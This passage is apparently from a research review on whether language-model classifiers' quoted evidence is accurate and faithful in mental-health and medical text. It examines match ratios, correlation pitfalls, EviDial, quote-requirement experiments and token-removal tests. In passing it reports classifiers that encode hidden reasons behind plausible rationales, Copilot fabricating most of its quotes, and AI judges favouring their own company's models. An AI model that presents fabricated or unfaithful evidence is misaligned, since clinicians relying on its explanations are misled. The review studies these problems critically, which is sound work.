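The selector's choice of which words to show carries information about the label that the words themselves don't contain. In their example, a selector shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair color when it isn't. Neither fact is evidence about pneumonia, but anyone who knew the selector's rule could tell from which fact it showed whether pneumonia was likely.

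Encoding can also be less obvious. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, gives the example of a film review in which the writer mentions the history of Iran and is "disappointed" that the film was short. A selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed". The reader would see a sensible reason for the prediction but not the prejudice behind it.

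In the same way, a selector might use "My sister says she" to decide whether to pass on "feels hopeless". The classifier could then safely treat every "feels hopeless" it receives as the writer's own. Jethani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training a selector and classifier together favours leaving out words like "My sister says she", which determine what other evidence means but aren't evidence themselves. A clinician may need those words to check whose symptom it is.

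Jacovi and Goldberg tested for encoding by training another program to guess each system's prediction from only the positions of the selected words. For film reviews, where chance was 50%, it guessed right 69% of the time for the jointly trained design and 54% for FRESH. The positions therefore carried information about the predictions, though this doesn't prove that the classifiers used it. Separate training, as in FRESH, seems to reduce the problem but not remove it.

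Jointly trained systems can also learn from meaningless patterns. Liu and colleagues had a selector pick 10% of each beer review at random and trained a classifier on these snippets. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets. The snippets evidently contained little real evidence, and the first classifier did much worse on new reviews. In another example, the selector chose only a full stop as the explanation for a positive label.

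Select-then-predict designs also usually lose some accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg report that three such designs made 13% to 22% more errors on one set of film reviews than comparable models given the full text. The loss could be larger for mental health text, where the label may depend on many small remarks across a long post.

### Reasons given after a decision

One reply to this view is that a good reason is useful even if it didn't cause the decision. A clinician may form an impression within minutes and write down the reasons later. A colleague who reviews the notes can't know what produced the impression, but can still judge whether the recorded facts justify the diagnosis. If a classifier quotes a sentence in which someone says they have bought pills and chosen a date, a clinician should act on it whatever produced the label.

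Jacovi and Goldberg accept a version of this view in their second paper, which proposes a design called predict-select-verify. The classifier first labels the full text. A selector then picks words that support the label, and the system checks that the classifier gives the same label to those words alone. The selector can't affect the decision because the classifier has already made it, and accuracy doesn't suffer. With a cutoff of 0.5, the two spans from the invented post would pass this check, since the model gives them 0.55. They would pass even though the model was more confident without them, so the check guarantees little.

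They are much less willing to accept plausibility as a goal. They argue that a person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and that a system built to persuade may persuade just as well when it is wrong. But they acknowledge that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. In a thought experiment from their first paper, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, although the highlights give no information about how it reached its answers.

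The comparison with clinical notes works best when the quote alone justifies action. It works less well for the invented post, where the quote about sleep is only part of the evidence. In a long history of posts, a model could probably find a complaint about sleep or tiredness to justify almost any positive label. The colleague reviewing the notes can also ask the clinician what they left out.

Good quotes for past labels also don't show how the model will behave on the next post. A hospital choosing a classifier needs to know that, including whether the model reacts to the sister's hopelessness. For a clinician reading a single post, the objection is much weaker if the system presents its quotes as passages that may support the label, without claiming that they produced it. One entry in the 2026 Cup presented its quotes this way.

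## Do coverage, span length and count correlation measure accurate quoting?

Accurate copying matters even if it is far from enough, because an invented quote cannot support a label or be deleted from the source text to test its effect on the prediction. Prasad and McRoy concluded that their three small models quote accurately, and they published enough figures to check this. The calculations below use those figures but are not in their paper.

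### The match ratio is an upper limit

The match ratios were about 77% for Gemma, 86% for DeepSeek and 89% for Qwen. Gemma has the lowest ratio but the widest coverage, so ranking the models' quoting by coverage would put it first instead of last.

Every phrase the pipeline finds produces at least one span, and some produce two, so the true share of phrases found can't be higher than these ratios and is probably lower. Gemma averaged 14.99 quoted phrases and 11.59 spans per post, so on average at least 3.4 phrases per post had no match. Over the 150 test posts, the minimum number of unmatched phrases is 510 for Gemma, about 270 for DeepSeek and about 215 for Qwen.

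Some of these phrases may not be inventions. The pipeline treats anything in quotation marks as evidence, so a quoted clinical term would count as a failed quote. It also searches only the body of each post, so it would miss anything a model quoted from the title. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a similar problem with quotes about plant and animal species. An exact search found 90.1% of 5.4 million quotes, but many of the failures came from a part of the records that the search didn't cover.

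### One post in detail

Prasad and McRoy print the matches for one post, about weight gain after a PCOS diagnosis. They call it representative, but all three models have lower match ratios on it than on the full test set. Gemma has 8 spans for 18 phrases (44%), DeepSeek 10 for 17 (59%) and Qwen 15 for 21 (71%). At least ten of Gemma's phrases therefore had no match.

These are DeepSeek's ten spans:

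| Quoted phrase | Matched span | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "weight gain" | weight gain | 2 |
| "Gained 4 kgs" | gained 4 kgs | 3 |
| "Gaining weight despite efforts" | gaining weight | 2 |
| "eating well" | eating well | 2 |
| "gained 4 kgs (uncontrollably)" | gained 4 kgs | 3 |
| "started going to the gym" (continues) | started going to the gym (continues) | 26 |
| "Lost almost 15 kgs... then gained 4 kgs (uncontrollably)" | lost almost 15 kgs | 4 |
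| The same phrase | gained 4 kgs | 3 |
| "Diagnosed with PCOS and started my antidepressants... two months ago" (continues) | diagnosed with PCOS and started my antidepressants | 7 |
| The same phrase | two months ago I started going to the gym (continues) | 30 |

The ten spans come from eight phrases, because two phrases contain an ellipsis and produced two spans each. The pipeline therefore found at least part of 8 of the 17 phrases, or 47%, while the match ratio is 59%.

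For three of those eight, it found only part of the phrase. One ends in "despite efforts", and the other two include "uncontrollably", which comes from an earlier sentence than the 4 kilograms. That leaves five phrases copied in full (29%), or four (24%) if ellipses aren't allowed. Even these lower figures may be too high, because the printed example cuts DeepSeek's longest quotes short and the missing text may contain copying errors.

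The pipeline also counts the same words repeatedly. "Gained 4 kgs" is three of the ten spans and appears inside two others. If DeepSeek had quoted that phrase ten more times, its match ratio would have risen to 20/27, or 74%, without any new evidence.

A phrase with one wrong word in the middle can also add more to the match ratio than a perfect copy, because the pipeline splits it into separate matches. For example, it split Qwen's near-copy of the user's request for advice into "on how" and "drop this weight". Qwen has the highest ratio on this post and also the shortest spans, averaging 4.9 tokens. Splitting would produce both results, so Qwen may not copy more accurately than Gemma.

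### Span length and coverage

Seven of DeepSeek's ten spans have four tokens or fewer, and the median is three. The mean is 8.2 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, because the two longest spans contain 56 of the 82 tokens. One of those two spans lies entirely inside the other.

The mean also leaves out whatever the model got wrong. "Gaining weight despite efforts" has four words but counts as a span of two, and a completely invented phrase doesn't count at all. Some of the short spans that Prasad and McRoy interpret as key phrases may be the only accurate part of a longer quote.

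Coverage handles repetition better because it counts each token once. DeepSeek's 82 tokens include only 47 different ones, which is 32.9% of a post of about 143 tokens. However, quoting phrases that aren't in the post doesn't lower coverage. If the model that labelled the invented post about sleep added ten more false quotes besides "I feel worthless", its match ratio would fall from 67% to 15%, but coverage would stay at 38.9%.

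Coverage also has no single correct value. A model that quoted every post in full would score 100% with no copying errors, but its quotes would save the reader no time. The right amount to quote depends on the post. In the data for the 2026 IEEE BigData Cup, the median post has 38 tokens and the longest has 2,066, according to *Beyond Final-Token Classification*. If the only relevant phrase were the six words "have not slept properly for weeks", the right coverage could be 16% for the median post but only 0.3% for the longest.

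Developers can raise coverage by asking a model to mark more text. In CLPsych 2025, Kim wanted a model to catch more signs of healthy functioning, so one version of the prompt encouraged it to mark as much of each passage as possible. In that prompt's examples, the marked phrases together filled the whole passage. The CLPsych organisers had introduced length weighting the year before to offset gains from marking more text. Coverage has no such correction, so the extra text would count as broader evidence.

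Zhang and colleagues measure a different kind of coverage, the share of claims in an answer that have a citation. This measure has a clear target, because 100% means that every claim has one. gpt-5-mini reached 100%, while gpt-4.1-mini reached 49.6%. For a mental health classifier, the equivalent would be the share of positive labels with at least one quote from the post. A model couldn't raise that score by quoting more text for a label that already had a quote.

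### Count correlation

The count correlation, on which Prasad and McRoy mainly base their conclusion about accuracy, doesn't show how many of the phrases match. Two invented models, each tested on four posts, illustrate this:

| | Phrases quoted | Matched spans | Share matched | Count correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4, 8, 12, 16 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 50% | 1 |
| Model B | 10, 10, 11, 11 | 10, 9, 10, 9 | 90% | 0 |

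Model A gets a perfect correlation even though it invents exactly half its quotes in every post, while Model B copies far more accurately and gets zero. The Pearson formula compares each count with its own average and divides by how much both counts vary, so inventing a constant share of quotes, or exactly three in every post, has no effect on the result.

Real models are less regular, but the problem remains. Suppose that each quoted phrase occurs in the post with probability p, independently of the others, and produces one span if it does. Let μ be the mean number of phrases per post and σ their standard deviation. Over many posts, the correlation then approaches

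r = √[pσ² / (pσ² + (1 − p)μ)].

DeepSeek and Qwen each produced about 13 phrases on average. At that mean, a model that invents half its quotes has an r of 0.64 if σ is 3, and a model that invents only one in ten has the same r if σ is 1. Readers therefore can't use the correlation to tell these models apart unless they also know how much the number of quotes varies.

Prasad and McRoy report correlations above 0.62 between the number of phrases quoted and the number matched. Squaring 0.62 gives 0.38, so a correlation of 0.62 means the number quoted accounts for about 38% of the variance in the number matched. A model that copied perfectly, with one span per phrase, would have a correlation of 1 as long as the number of quotes varied. A correlation of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence of accurate copying, because most of the variance is left to other causes, which could include invented phrases,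 paraphrases and phrases that split into several spans.

### A match in every post

Every test post has at least one matched span, so having a match can't help a clinician decide which predictions to trust. Gemma got at least one label wrong on 37 posts, DeepSeek on 38 and Qwen on 42, and all of those posts have matches. So do the 59 posts that the annotators gave no label, including 13 that Gemma flagged.

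A model can quote one of the 59 posts to explain a "no", so quoting one is not in itself a mistake. But it is very easy to get at least one match per post. If a model invented 13 quotes for each post, and 30% of them happened to share a short fragment with the post, about 99% of posts would still have at least one match.

### What the figures can detect

These measures are still useful because they take very little effort to compute and would expose a model that made up most of its evidence, as some have done. In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025) had Microsoft's Copilot find themes in five published health datasets and support them with quotes. They searched the data for each whole quote, then for three-word stretches and key words. On average, 58% of Copilot's quotes were fabricated, though the rate varied widely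 between datasets.

Jowsey and colleagues also checked the original human analyses and classed 15% of the quotes in them as fabricated. This may be partly because one team had published only 15 of its 54 interviews, so quotes from the other 39 would have had no match.

*Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) reports no such problem in an AI analysis of one of the same datasets, which used a different procedure. All 21 quotes in a sample appeared word for word in the data. Since results can differ this much, developers need to check their own system instead of relying on someone else's figure, and an automatic check makes that practical.

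The published averages show that the three PCOS models copied a lot of real text. Accidental matches are usually a few words long, so they are unlikely to produce mean span lengths between 6.3 and 7.8 words. Prasad and McRoy record where each span starts and ends, so they could also check, without collecting new data, whether the models quoted mostly from the beginning of each text. Jowsey and colleagues noticed this pattern in Copilot, which took most of its quotes from the first two or three pages even when a dataset had more than 150.

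### A better report

The most useful single measure would be the share of distinct quotes that appear in full in the post, ignoring differences in case, spacing and quotation mark style. Each quote would count once, however many spans it produced or labels it supported. Manduru and Domeniconi already process their evidence similarly, keeping only continuous stretches of the post and removing duplicate spans before further processing.

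Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, report the share of exact quotes in education plans. Each parental concern has its own field for a quote, so evidence isn't confused with other text in quotation marks. All 17 of the experts' quotes passed the same check, which suggests that the rule doesn't reject good quotes. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model raised its share of exact quotes from 25% (7 of 28) to 81% (17 of 21). The interviews were synthetic and the numbers are small, but it is clear what the percentages count.

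Evaluations should report approximate matches on a separate line and state the matching rule. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of a model's quotes counted as invented when a match required 80% similarity, and 6.1% when it required 70%. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that compares research papers, looks for passages that match at least 60% of a quote's tokens. A 60% rule would reject "Gaining weight despite efforts", since only half of its words match. But it would accept "gained 4 kgs (uncontrollably)", so readers should be able to see how many quotes count as matches only because of the approximate rule.

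A minimum length would stop fragments such as "on how" from counting as evidence, but it would also exclude meaningful two-word quotes such as "feels hopeless". A sensible rule would accept a short quote if the model copied all of it, and require at least four or five consecutive words before giving credit for part of a longer quote. The report could then list short quotes separately, since they are the most likely to match by accident.

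To measure how often that happens, researchers could run the same pipeline on the wrong post. They would take the quotes a model wrote for one post and search for them in another of similar length, from the same forum and with the same labels. Posts about PCOS share many phrases, such as "diagnosed with PCOS" and "weight gain", so some quotes would match anyway. If a share s of the quotes match the right post and a share b match the wrong one, a rough estimate of the share that the model really copied is

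(s − b) / (1 − b).

If 85% of quotes match the right post and 40% match a wrong one, the estimated share of genuine quotes is 75%. This assumes that an invented quote is no more likely to match the right post than another post. It probably is more likely, because the model generated the quote with the right post as input, so 75% may still be too high.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, used a similar baseline for numbers in research papers written by AI agents. The baseline, which checks only whether a number appears anywhere in an agent's files, accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment. Their program therefore also searches for nearby false values, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if its context in the files fits the claim better than the context of any false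 value does. Human annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. They also traced more than half of the numbers it didn't certify, so a failed match warrants another check but doesn't prove that the agent invented the number.

Finally, researchers should report the results separately for correct and incorrect labels. Prasad and McRoy could do this with their existing data, for instance by comparing the quotes behind Gemma's correct positive labels with those for the 13 posts it wrongly flagged. If the wrong labels had many more invented quotes, a clinician could treat an invented quote as a warning about the label. If the shares were about equal, checking that quotes were copied accurately would not help the clinician judge whether the label was right. With only 13 wrongly flagged posts, the comparison would have wide margins of error. Researchers should calculate these by resampling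 whole posts, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did with whole papers, because one post with many bad quotes could otherwise be counted as many independent failures.

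## Does requiring a quote make predictions better supported?

Scores such as citation coverage measure the quotes a model has already written, so they can't show whether asking for quotes improves predictions. It plausibly could, because a model that has to quote a decisive sentence might decline to answer instead of guessing when an interview contains none. Xu and colleagues tested this with their dataset EviDial, which records whether each interview contains enough evidence to judge each symptom.

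### How EviDial decides what an interview supports

EviDial contains 382 dialogues about depression. Of these, 99 are diagnostic interviews from PDCH, a dataset from a Chinese hospital, with symptom scores from the Hamilton depression scale. Another 271 are English interviews from E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, with PHQ-8 scores. The other 12 are simulated. Xu and colleagues left these and repeat visits by the same patient out of the main analysis, leaving 343 people. With eight symptoms per person, there are 2,744 person-symptom pairs, which the paper calls cells.

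A statement counts as evidence in a cell if it concerns the right person and period, it covers enough of the symptom to bear on the answer, and the participant does not take it back later.

In the paper's example, someone says that their mother can't sleep, that they had terrible insomnia in college and that they haven't been sleeping well this week. Only the remark about this week counts as evidence of a sleep problem, and it stops counting when the person adds that they meant last month. A classifier could still quote several remarks about sleep word for word, although none of them would support predicting a sleep problem.

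The statements that survive these rules put the cell in one of four states, depending on which answers they leave open. The examples here are invented:

| State | Answers still possible | Example for sleep problems |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No eligible statement | "My mother can't sleep." |
| Partial | Yes or no | "I fall asleep easily." |
| Sufficient | Only one | "I have not slept properly for weeks." |
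| Conflicting | Neither | "I barely slept this week" and "I slept well all week" |

### How much evidence the interviews contain

The text had too little evidence to determine the answer in 82.8% of cells. Of all cells, 42.6% had no eligible evidence and 40.2% had only partial evidence. The remaining 468 cells (17.1%) had enough.

Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of PDCH cells but only 1.9% of E-DAIC cells. PDCH makes up about a fifth of the data but supplies roughly 427 of the 468 sufficient cells. Overall, evidence was insufficient in 82.8% of cells, but that rate would have been about 62% if both sources had contributed equal numbers of cells, so it does not describe depression interviews in general.

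Xu and colleagues can't isolate the cause because the sources also differ in language, questionnaire and preparation. The kind of interview probably matters, since PDCH interviews aim at a diagnosis and have a median of 276 speaker turns, while E-DAIC interviews explore distress more loosely and have a median of 60. The researchers also had a language model reformat the E-DAIC transcripts without verifying that this preserved their meaning, so the reformatting may have removed some evidence.

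The rarity of explicit denials explains only part of the shortage. Even when the symptom was labeled present, 76.0% of cells lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 91.7% when it was labeled absent. In 100 cells, however, the interview sufficiently supported a symptom that was labeled absent.

### Correct answers without support

Xu and colleagues gave 87 of the cells to three lightweight models: Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-plus. They scored the answers with two measures. Let U be the number of correct predictions for which the evidence is absent, partial or conflicting, and D the number for which sufficient evidence points the other way. "Correct" here means only that the prediction matches the recorded label. If N is the number of predictions requested and C the number that were correct, then

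unsupported-correct rate = (U + D) / N

unsupported share of correct predictions = (U + D) / C.

The full formulas also exclude cells without an evidence verdict, but this test had no such cells. When Gemini answered directly, it matched 52 of the 87 labels, and 43 of those matches lacked support. Its unsupported-correct rate was 43/87, or 0.494, and the unsupported share of its correct predictions was 43/52, or 0.827.

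Each model answered under four prompts. The direct prompt asked whether the symptom was present and allowed the model to abstain. The quote prompt also required the model to quote a decisive statement from the patient and check the person, period and scope it referred to. The sufficiency gate required a yes or no and a judgment of whether the interview contained enough information, and the answer was discarded if the model judged the information insufficient. The last prompt had the model list the evidence, assign one of the four states and answer only if the evidence was sufficient.

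The unsupported-correct rate was 0.483 to 0.494 with direct answers and 0.471 to 0.540 with a required quote. The gate lowered it to between 0.207 and 0.402, but the models then answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of the cells. Converting the published rates for two of the models back into counts shows where the changes came from:

| Model and prompt | Answered | Correct | Correct but unsupported | Correct and supported |
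|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, direct | 82 | 52 | 43 | 9 |
| Gemini, quote | 78 | 56 | 47 | 9 |
| Gemini, gate | 30 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemini, four states | 86 | 32 | 31 | 1 |
| GPT, direct | 83 | 52 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT, quote | 71 | 52 | 41 | 11 |
| GPT, gate | 59 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| GPT, four states | 46 | 36 | 32 | 4 |

Requiring a quote hardly changed the number of correct and supported answers, but it reduced the number of wrong ones from 30 to 22 for Gemini and from 31 to 19 for GPT. Both models were therefore right more often when they answered. The gate removed more wrong answers and many unsupported correct ones, but added no supported ones. Across all twelve combinations of model and prompt, between 69.2% and 96.9% of correct predictions lacked support.

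The table also shows that a lower unsupported-correct rate doesn't necessarily mean predictions are better supported, so the rate needs to appear beside other figures. Gemini's rate fell from 0.494 with the direct prompt to 0.356 with the four-state prompt because it gave far fewer correct answers. Only one of those answers had support.

With the quote prompt, Gemini still answered 78 of the 87 cells, although it could abstain and few interviews contained a decisive statement. It must often have treated weaker statements as decisive. EviDial's measures can't show what was wrong with those statements, because they test whether the interview supports the label without checking the quote. A model could therefore quote the wrong sentence and still have its answer counted as supported. AnchorSIPS would detect the wrong quote.

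### Why the unsupported share is hard to interpret

Xu and colleagues warn that these shares largely reflect how little evidence the data contains. A program that guessed at random, without using the interviews, would match about half the labels. Across the full dataset, the text sufficiently supports the recorded label in only 368 of the 2,744 cells, so about 87% of the program's correct answers would be unsupported. The models' shares with direct prompts are not much lower, at 81% to 83%.

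A program that always answered "yes" would do better still, even though, unlike Gemini, it would not read the interviews. Its correct answers would be the cells with positive labels, of which 76.0% lack sufficient evidence. These comparisons use the full dataset rather than the 87 test cells, but they show that a high unsupported share does not prove that a model ignored the text. Xu and colleagues make no claim about how the models reason.

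The test was also small, with 87 cells and one run per condition. The 95% interval for Gemini's unsupported-correct rate was 0.38 to 0.61 with direct answers and 0.44 to 0.64 with required quotes. Stronger models might be better at recognising when to abstain.

### Can language models judge evidence?

Three other language models, qwen3.8-max, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-sonnet-4-6, judged whether each interview contained enough evidence. They gave 5,240 valid verdicts, fewer than two per cell on average, and Gemini gave none on the Chinese interviews. Xu and colleagues combined the verdicts using a statistical model that treats each cell's true state as hidden and estimates how likely each judge is to give each verdict in each state.

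Xu and colleagues tested the judges by editing dialogues so that the right verdict was known. One edit added a remark about someone else's symptom to a dialogue that already had sufficient evidence, which should have left the verdict unchanged. Claude gave the right verdict in 2 of 11 such cases, and Gemini and Qwen in none. Across all the edits, individual judges gave the right verdict 4% to 28% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for people. Some early failures came from technical errors and mismatched instructions, but the judges still failed after the researchers fixed these.

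The judges were also unreliable on denials. When the researchers inserted a denial that should have settled the answer, Gemini rated it sufficient in 10 of 16 valid verdicts and Claude in none of 5. In the combined verdicts, no text was judged sufficient to rule out a symptom, so every correct "no" from the tested models counted as unsupported, even if the participant had clearly denied the symptom.

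A human check makes the main result more credible. Two annotators labelled 120 cells without seeing the automated verdicts, and a third person settled disagreements. The final human verdicts matched the automated ones in 76.5% of cells. When Xu and colleagues rescored the model answers for the overlapping cells using the human verdicts, the average unsupported share was 79.1%, compared with 81.8% using the automated verdicts, and no condition changed by more than 4.9 percentage points. Errors by the automated judges evidently did not cause the shortage of evidence, though they could still distort smaller differences between prompts.

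Agreement between judges would have been much less reassuring. An earlier panel of five automated judges agreed unanimously on 73.1% of cells, but Xu and colleagues calculate that the five supplied about as much information as 1.4 independent raters. That calculation can understate how independent the judges are. Xu and colleagues explain in their appendix that five accurate raters who made rare, independent mistakes would produce nearly the same figure, because they would usually all be right.

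Separating shared knowledge from shared mistakes requires known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had these for a general language task. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Adding more language models to a panel may therefore do little to correct mistakes about evidence.

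Results from other medical tasks vary. In Zhang and colleagues' study of clinical guidelines, the judge agreed with two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Its kappas with them were 0.858 and 0.810, and the kappa between the annotators was 0.853. The judge's task was much easier than EviDial's because it only had to compare a short claim with a short quote, without searching a long interview for a later retraction.

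Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the final message in medical conversations and tested whether models responded with suitable caution. On a sample of 50 responses, four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. One independent clinician approved 52% and another 70%, so how lenient the judges look depends partly on which clinician they are compared with. The judges also tended to favor models from their own company, even after Afrasyab adjusted for general leniency. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that judges' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks, so a judge that works well on one kind of evidence still needs testing on another.

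### Adding a quote to labels for trial abstracts

In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) tested a quote requirement on cancer research with three larger models. They gave the models the titles and abstracts of 200 randomised trials and asked whether each trial admitted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread), both or neither. The models could also answer "unclear".

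The models gave only a label in one condition, and a label with a verbatim quote from the abstract in the other. Each condition was run three times per trial, all as separate requests, so an earlier answer could not influence a later one. A program accepted a quote only if it matched the abstract exactly after normalising spaces. Three language models then judged whether the quote supported the label, using only the label and the quote.

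| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trials, label only | 78.5% | 93.0% | 78.5% |
| Correct trials, with quote | 77.5% | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Answered "unclear", label only | 13.8% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Answered "unclear", with quote | 15.7% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Runs with an exact quote | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predictions judged supported | 73.8–78.8% | 48.0–59.0% | 67.2–73.5% |

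The accuracy figures use the majority answer from the three runs. Only Claude's accuracy showed a statistically significant drop, equivalent to 12 of the 200 trials. All three models abstained slightly more often when they had to quote, and Gemini's share of answers in an invalid format rose from 1.5% to 5.0%.

Gemini was the most accurate model but had the lowest share of supported predictions, whichever model judged them. Its quotes also varied the most between runs. The average word overlap between its quotes for the same trial was 0.664, compared with about 0.90 for the other two models. Its labels stayed mostly the same, so a reviewer could receive different justifications for the same label in different runs.

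Some predictions lack support because of how the labels were made, much as in EviDial. The annotators had consulted the full articles, but the models were given only the abstracts. In seven trials, one annotator changed the label from "metastatic" to "both" after the full text showed that patients with localised disease were also eligible. A model could match such a label by luck but might have no text to quote for it.

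The experiment can't show whether the quote requirement made predictions better supported, because the judges rated quotes and the label-only answers had none. To compare the conditions, researchers would need to decide whether each abstract supported the label, regardless of what the model quoted. EviDial does this for interviews.

When Windisch and colleagues kept only the predictions that a judge considered supported, Claude's average F1 across the four classes rose from 0.777 to between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. A hospital could accept those predictions and have a person review the rest. But no experts checked the judges' decisions, so it is uncertain how many of the discarded quotes were inadequate.

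### Training a model to find evidence first

Unlike a prompt, training can change what a model has learned to do. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis codes to clinical notes. The model learned to write each piece of evidence before the code it supports so, unlike models that write the label first, it chooses the code with the evidence already in its output.

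Including evidence in the training answers evidently helped the model choose the right codes. With 248 training documents, it raised F1 from 36.8 to 43.9 out of 100. With about 120,000 documents, for which another language model had extracted the evidence, F1 rose from 47.0 to 55.7 on the same test set.

The researchers then added 200,000 short passages, each paired with its code. The share of the model's evidence that overlapped at least partly with experts' highlights rose from 67.1% to 74.5%, while the share copied exactly fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Because nearly all the evidence was already copied exactly, the exact-copy rate could hardly have reflected the improvement in which passages the model quoted.

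The few copying failures show that models can rewrite text even when their training answers contain quotes. The model wrote "Macrosytosis" for "Macrocytosis", "emia" for "anemia", and "fell from a ladder" for "fall from ladder". It also replaced "vtach/vfib arrest" with "ventricular fibrillation", which expands one abbreviation but omits ventricular tachycardia and the cardiac arrest.

Coding data also contain labels that the available text can't support. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a language model to find evidence in the hospital records of MIMIC-IV, a large public dataset, it found none for 20.6% of 1.77 million code assignments. Hospital coders had used each patient's full chart, but the public dataset contains only the discharge summaries. A model trained to quote evidence for every code would sometimes have to learn to quote irrelevant text. The researchers avoided this by allowing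 the language model to report that it had found no evidence.

Training on evidence does not always beat training on labels. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, compared the two approaches on legal contracts, using a 9-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Accuracy | Evidence F1 | Verbatim quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 0.747 | 0.493 | 59.7% |
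| Labels only | 0.896 | 0.564 | 72.9% |
| Labels, reasons and quotes | 0.797 | 0.556 | 70.1% |

The model trained only on labels had no quotes in its training answers, yet when asked for quotes, it gave better ones than before training. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that it could already find evidence and that better verdicts brought out this ability. When the model wrongly classified a contract as not mentioning something, it returned no evidence, so correcting the verdict also recovered the quote. The quotes in the third condition came from language models, not experts, and each method had only one training run. The result does not contradict the gain in medical coding, but it shows that better labels can lead to better quotes, as well as the reverse.

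### Accuracy, abstention and support

In these medical studies, the most consistent effect of adding a quote requirement to a prompt was that models abstained more often. This happened with all three models in the trial experiment and with Gemini and GPT in EviDial. The effect on accuracy was less predictable. In the trial experiment, two models stayed about as accurate and the third became less accurate. The larger gains in medical coding came from training, so adding a quote requirement to a prompt probably won't match them.

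Whether support improves depends on why it was missing. In the guideline study by Zhang and colleagues, most of the missing evidence was in the sections the models had already read. When a second model searched those sections for better quotes, the share of claude-opus-5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. A stricter prompt that required quotes to support every point of a claim also improved support for most models. But searching can't find evidence for a prediction about sleep if the interview never covers sleep. For most EviDial cells, the best available response is to abstain, so that a clinician can ask about the symptom.

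Instructions about evidence can change which people a classifier flags as well as how many. Lin's study did not require quotes, but an instruction to count unmentioned symptoms as absent changed 21% of screening decisions. It changed 14% when each rater had to flag the same number of people. A developer who adds a quote requirement to a working classifier should therefore remeasure its error rates and reset its threshold if necessary.

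## Do quoted spans show what decided the prediction?

A model may abstain more often when it has to quote, but that doesn't show that the quoted phrases affected its labels. No published mental health study seems to have removed or changed the phrases a classifier itself quoted as evidence and then rerun the classifier. The closest experiments remove words that another method picked out, and the main tests of citations and stated reasons come from other fields.

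### Removing words from mental health text

Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*. They trained models to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation, then averaged the probabilities from three of the models. They used Integrated Gradients to score how strongly each word had pushed each model towards its prediction.

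The researchers then removed five words at a time and checked whether the combined label stayed correct. They tested 98 posts where the combined label was right but one of the three models was wrong, and 282 posts where all three models were right. They removed either random words, words that all three models scored highly, or words whose scores differed most between the models.

| Five words removed | Label still correct, one model wrong | Label still correct, all models right |
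|---|---|---|
| Random words | 88.4% | 98.3% |
| High scores in all three models | 85.7% | 97.9% |
| Most different scores | 41.8% | 81.2% |

Some words did affect the label. In the 98 posts where one model was wrong, removing the words whose scores differed most changed the combination's label 57 times, and 52 of those changes were to the answer of the model that was wrong. Boulila and colleagues caution that these may just be the most informative words, and that removing them also alters the surrounding text.

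The middle row is more worrying for anyone who relies on highlights. Words that all three models weight heavily are an obvious choice to show a reader, but removing them changed 14% of labels, hardly more than removing random words did. Without the random baseline, that 14% could have been mistaken for proof that these words mattered. The difference was probably small because the posts contained other evidence of the same kind. The heavily weighted group also left out any words already in the "most different" group, so it may have missed some important ones.

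*DepressionAgent* (2026) tested a system that assesses depression from the transcript, sound and images of YouTube video blogs. Masking explicit depression-related words in the transcripts lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 90.2%. Removing the whole sentences that contained them lowered it to 86.9%. The additional errors were mainly missed cases of depression, as recall fell from 93.7% to 82.7% while precision stayed at about 93%.

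These sentences evidently helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers did not test masking the same number of random sentences, so some of the drop may come from having less text. They also left the audio unchanged. The underlying model processes audio directly, so it could still have picked up the masked words, which would make the effect look too small.

An earlier study, *Exploring Complex Mental Health Symptoms via Classifying Social Media Data* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2024), built its classifiers on RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification. One predicted which people posting about anxiety would later post in an ADHD forum, with an accuracy of 0.89. Another decided whether posts about Lyme disease also concerned mental health. The researchers split each post at its punctuation marks, hid each phrase in turn, and highlighted the ones that changed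 the classifier's output most when hidden.

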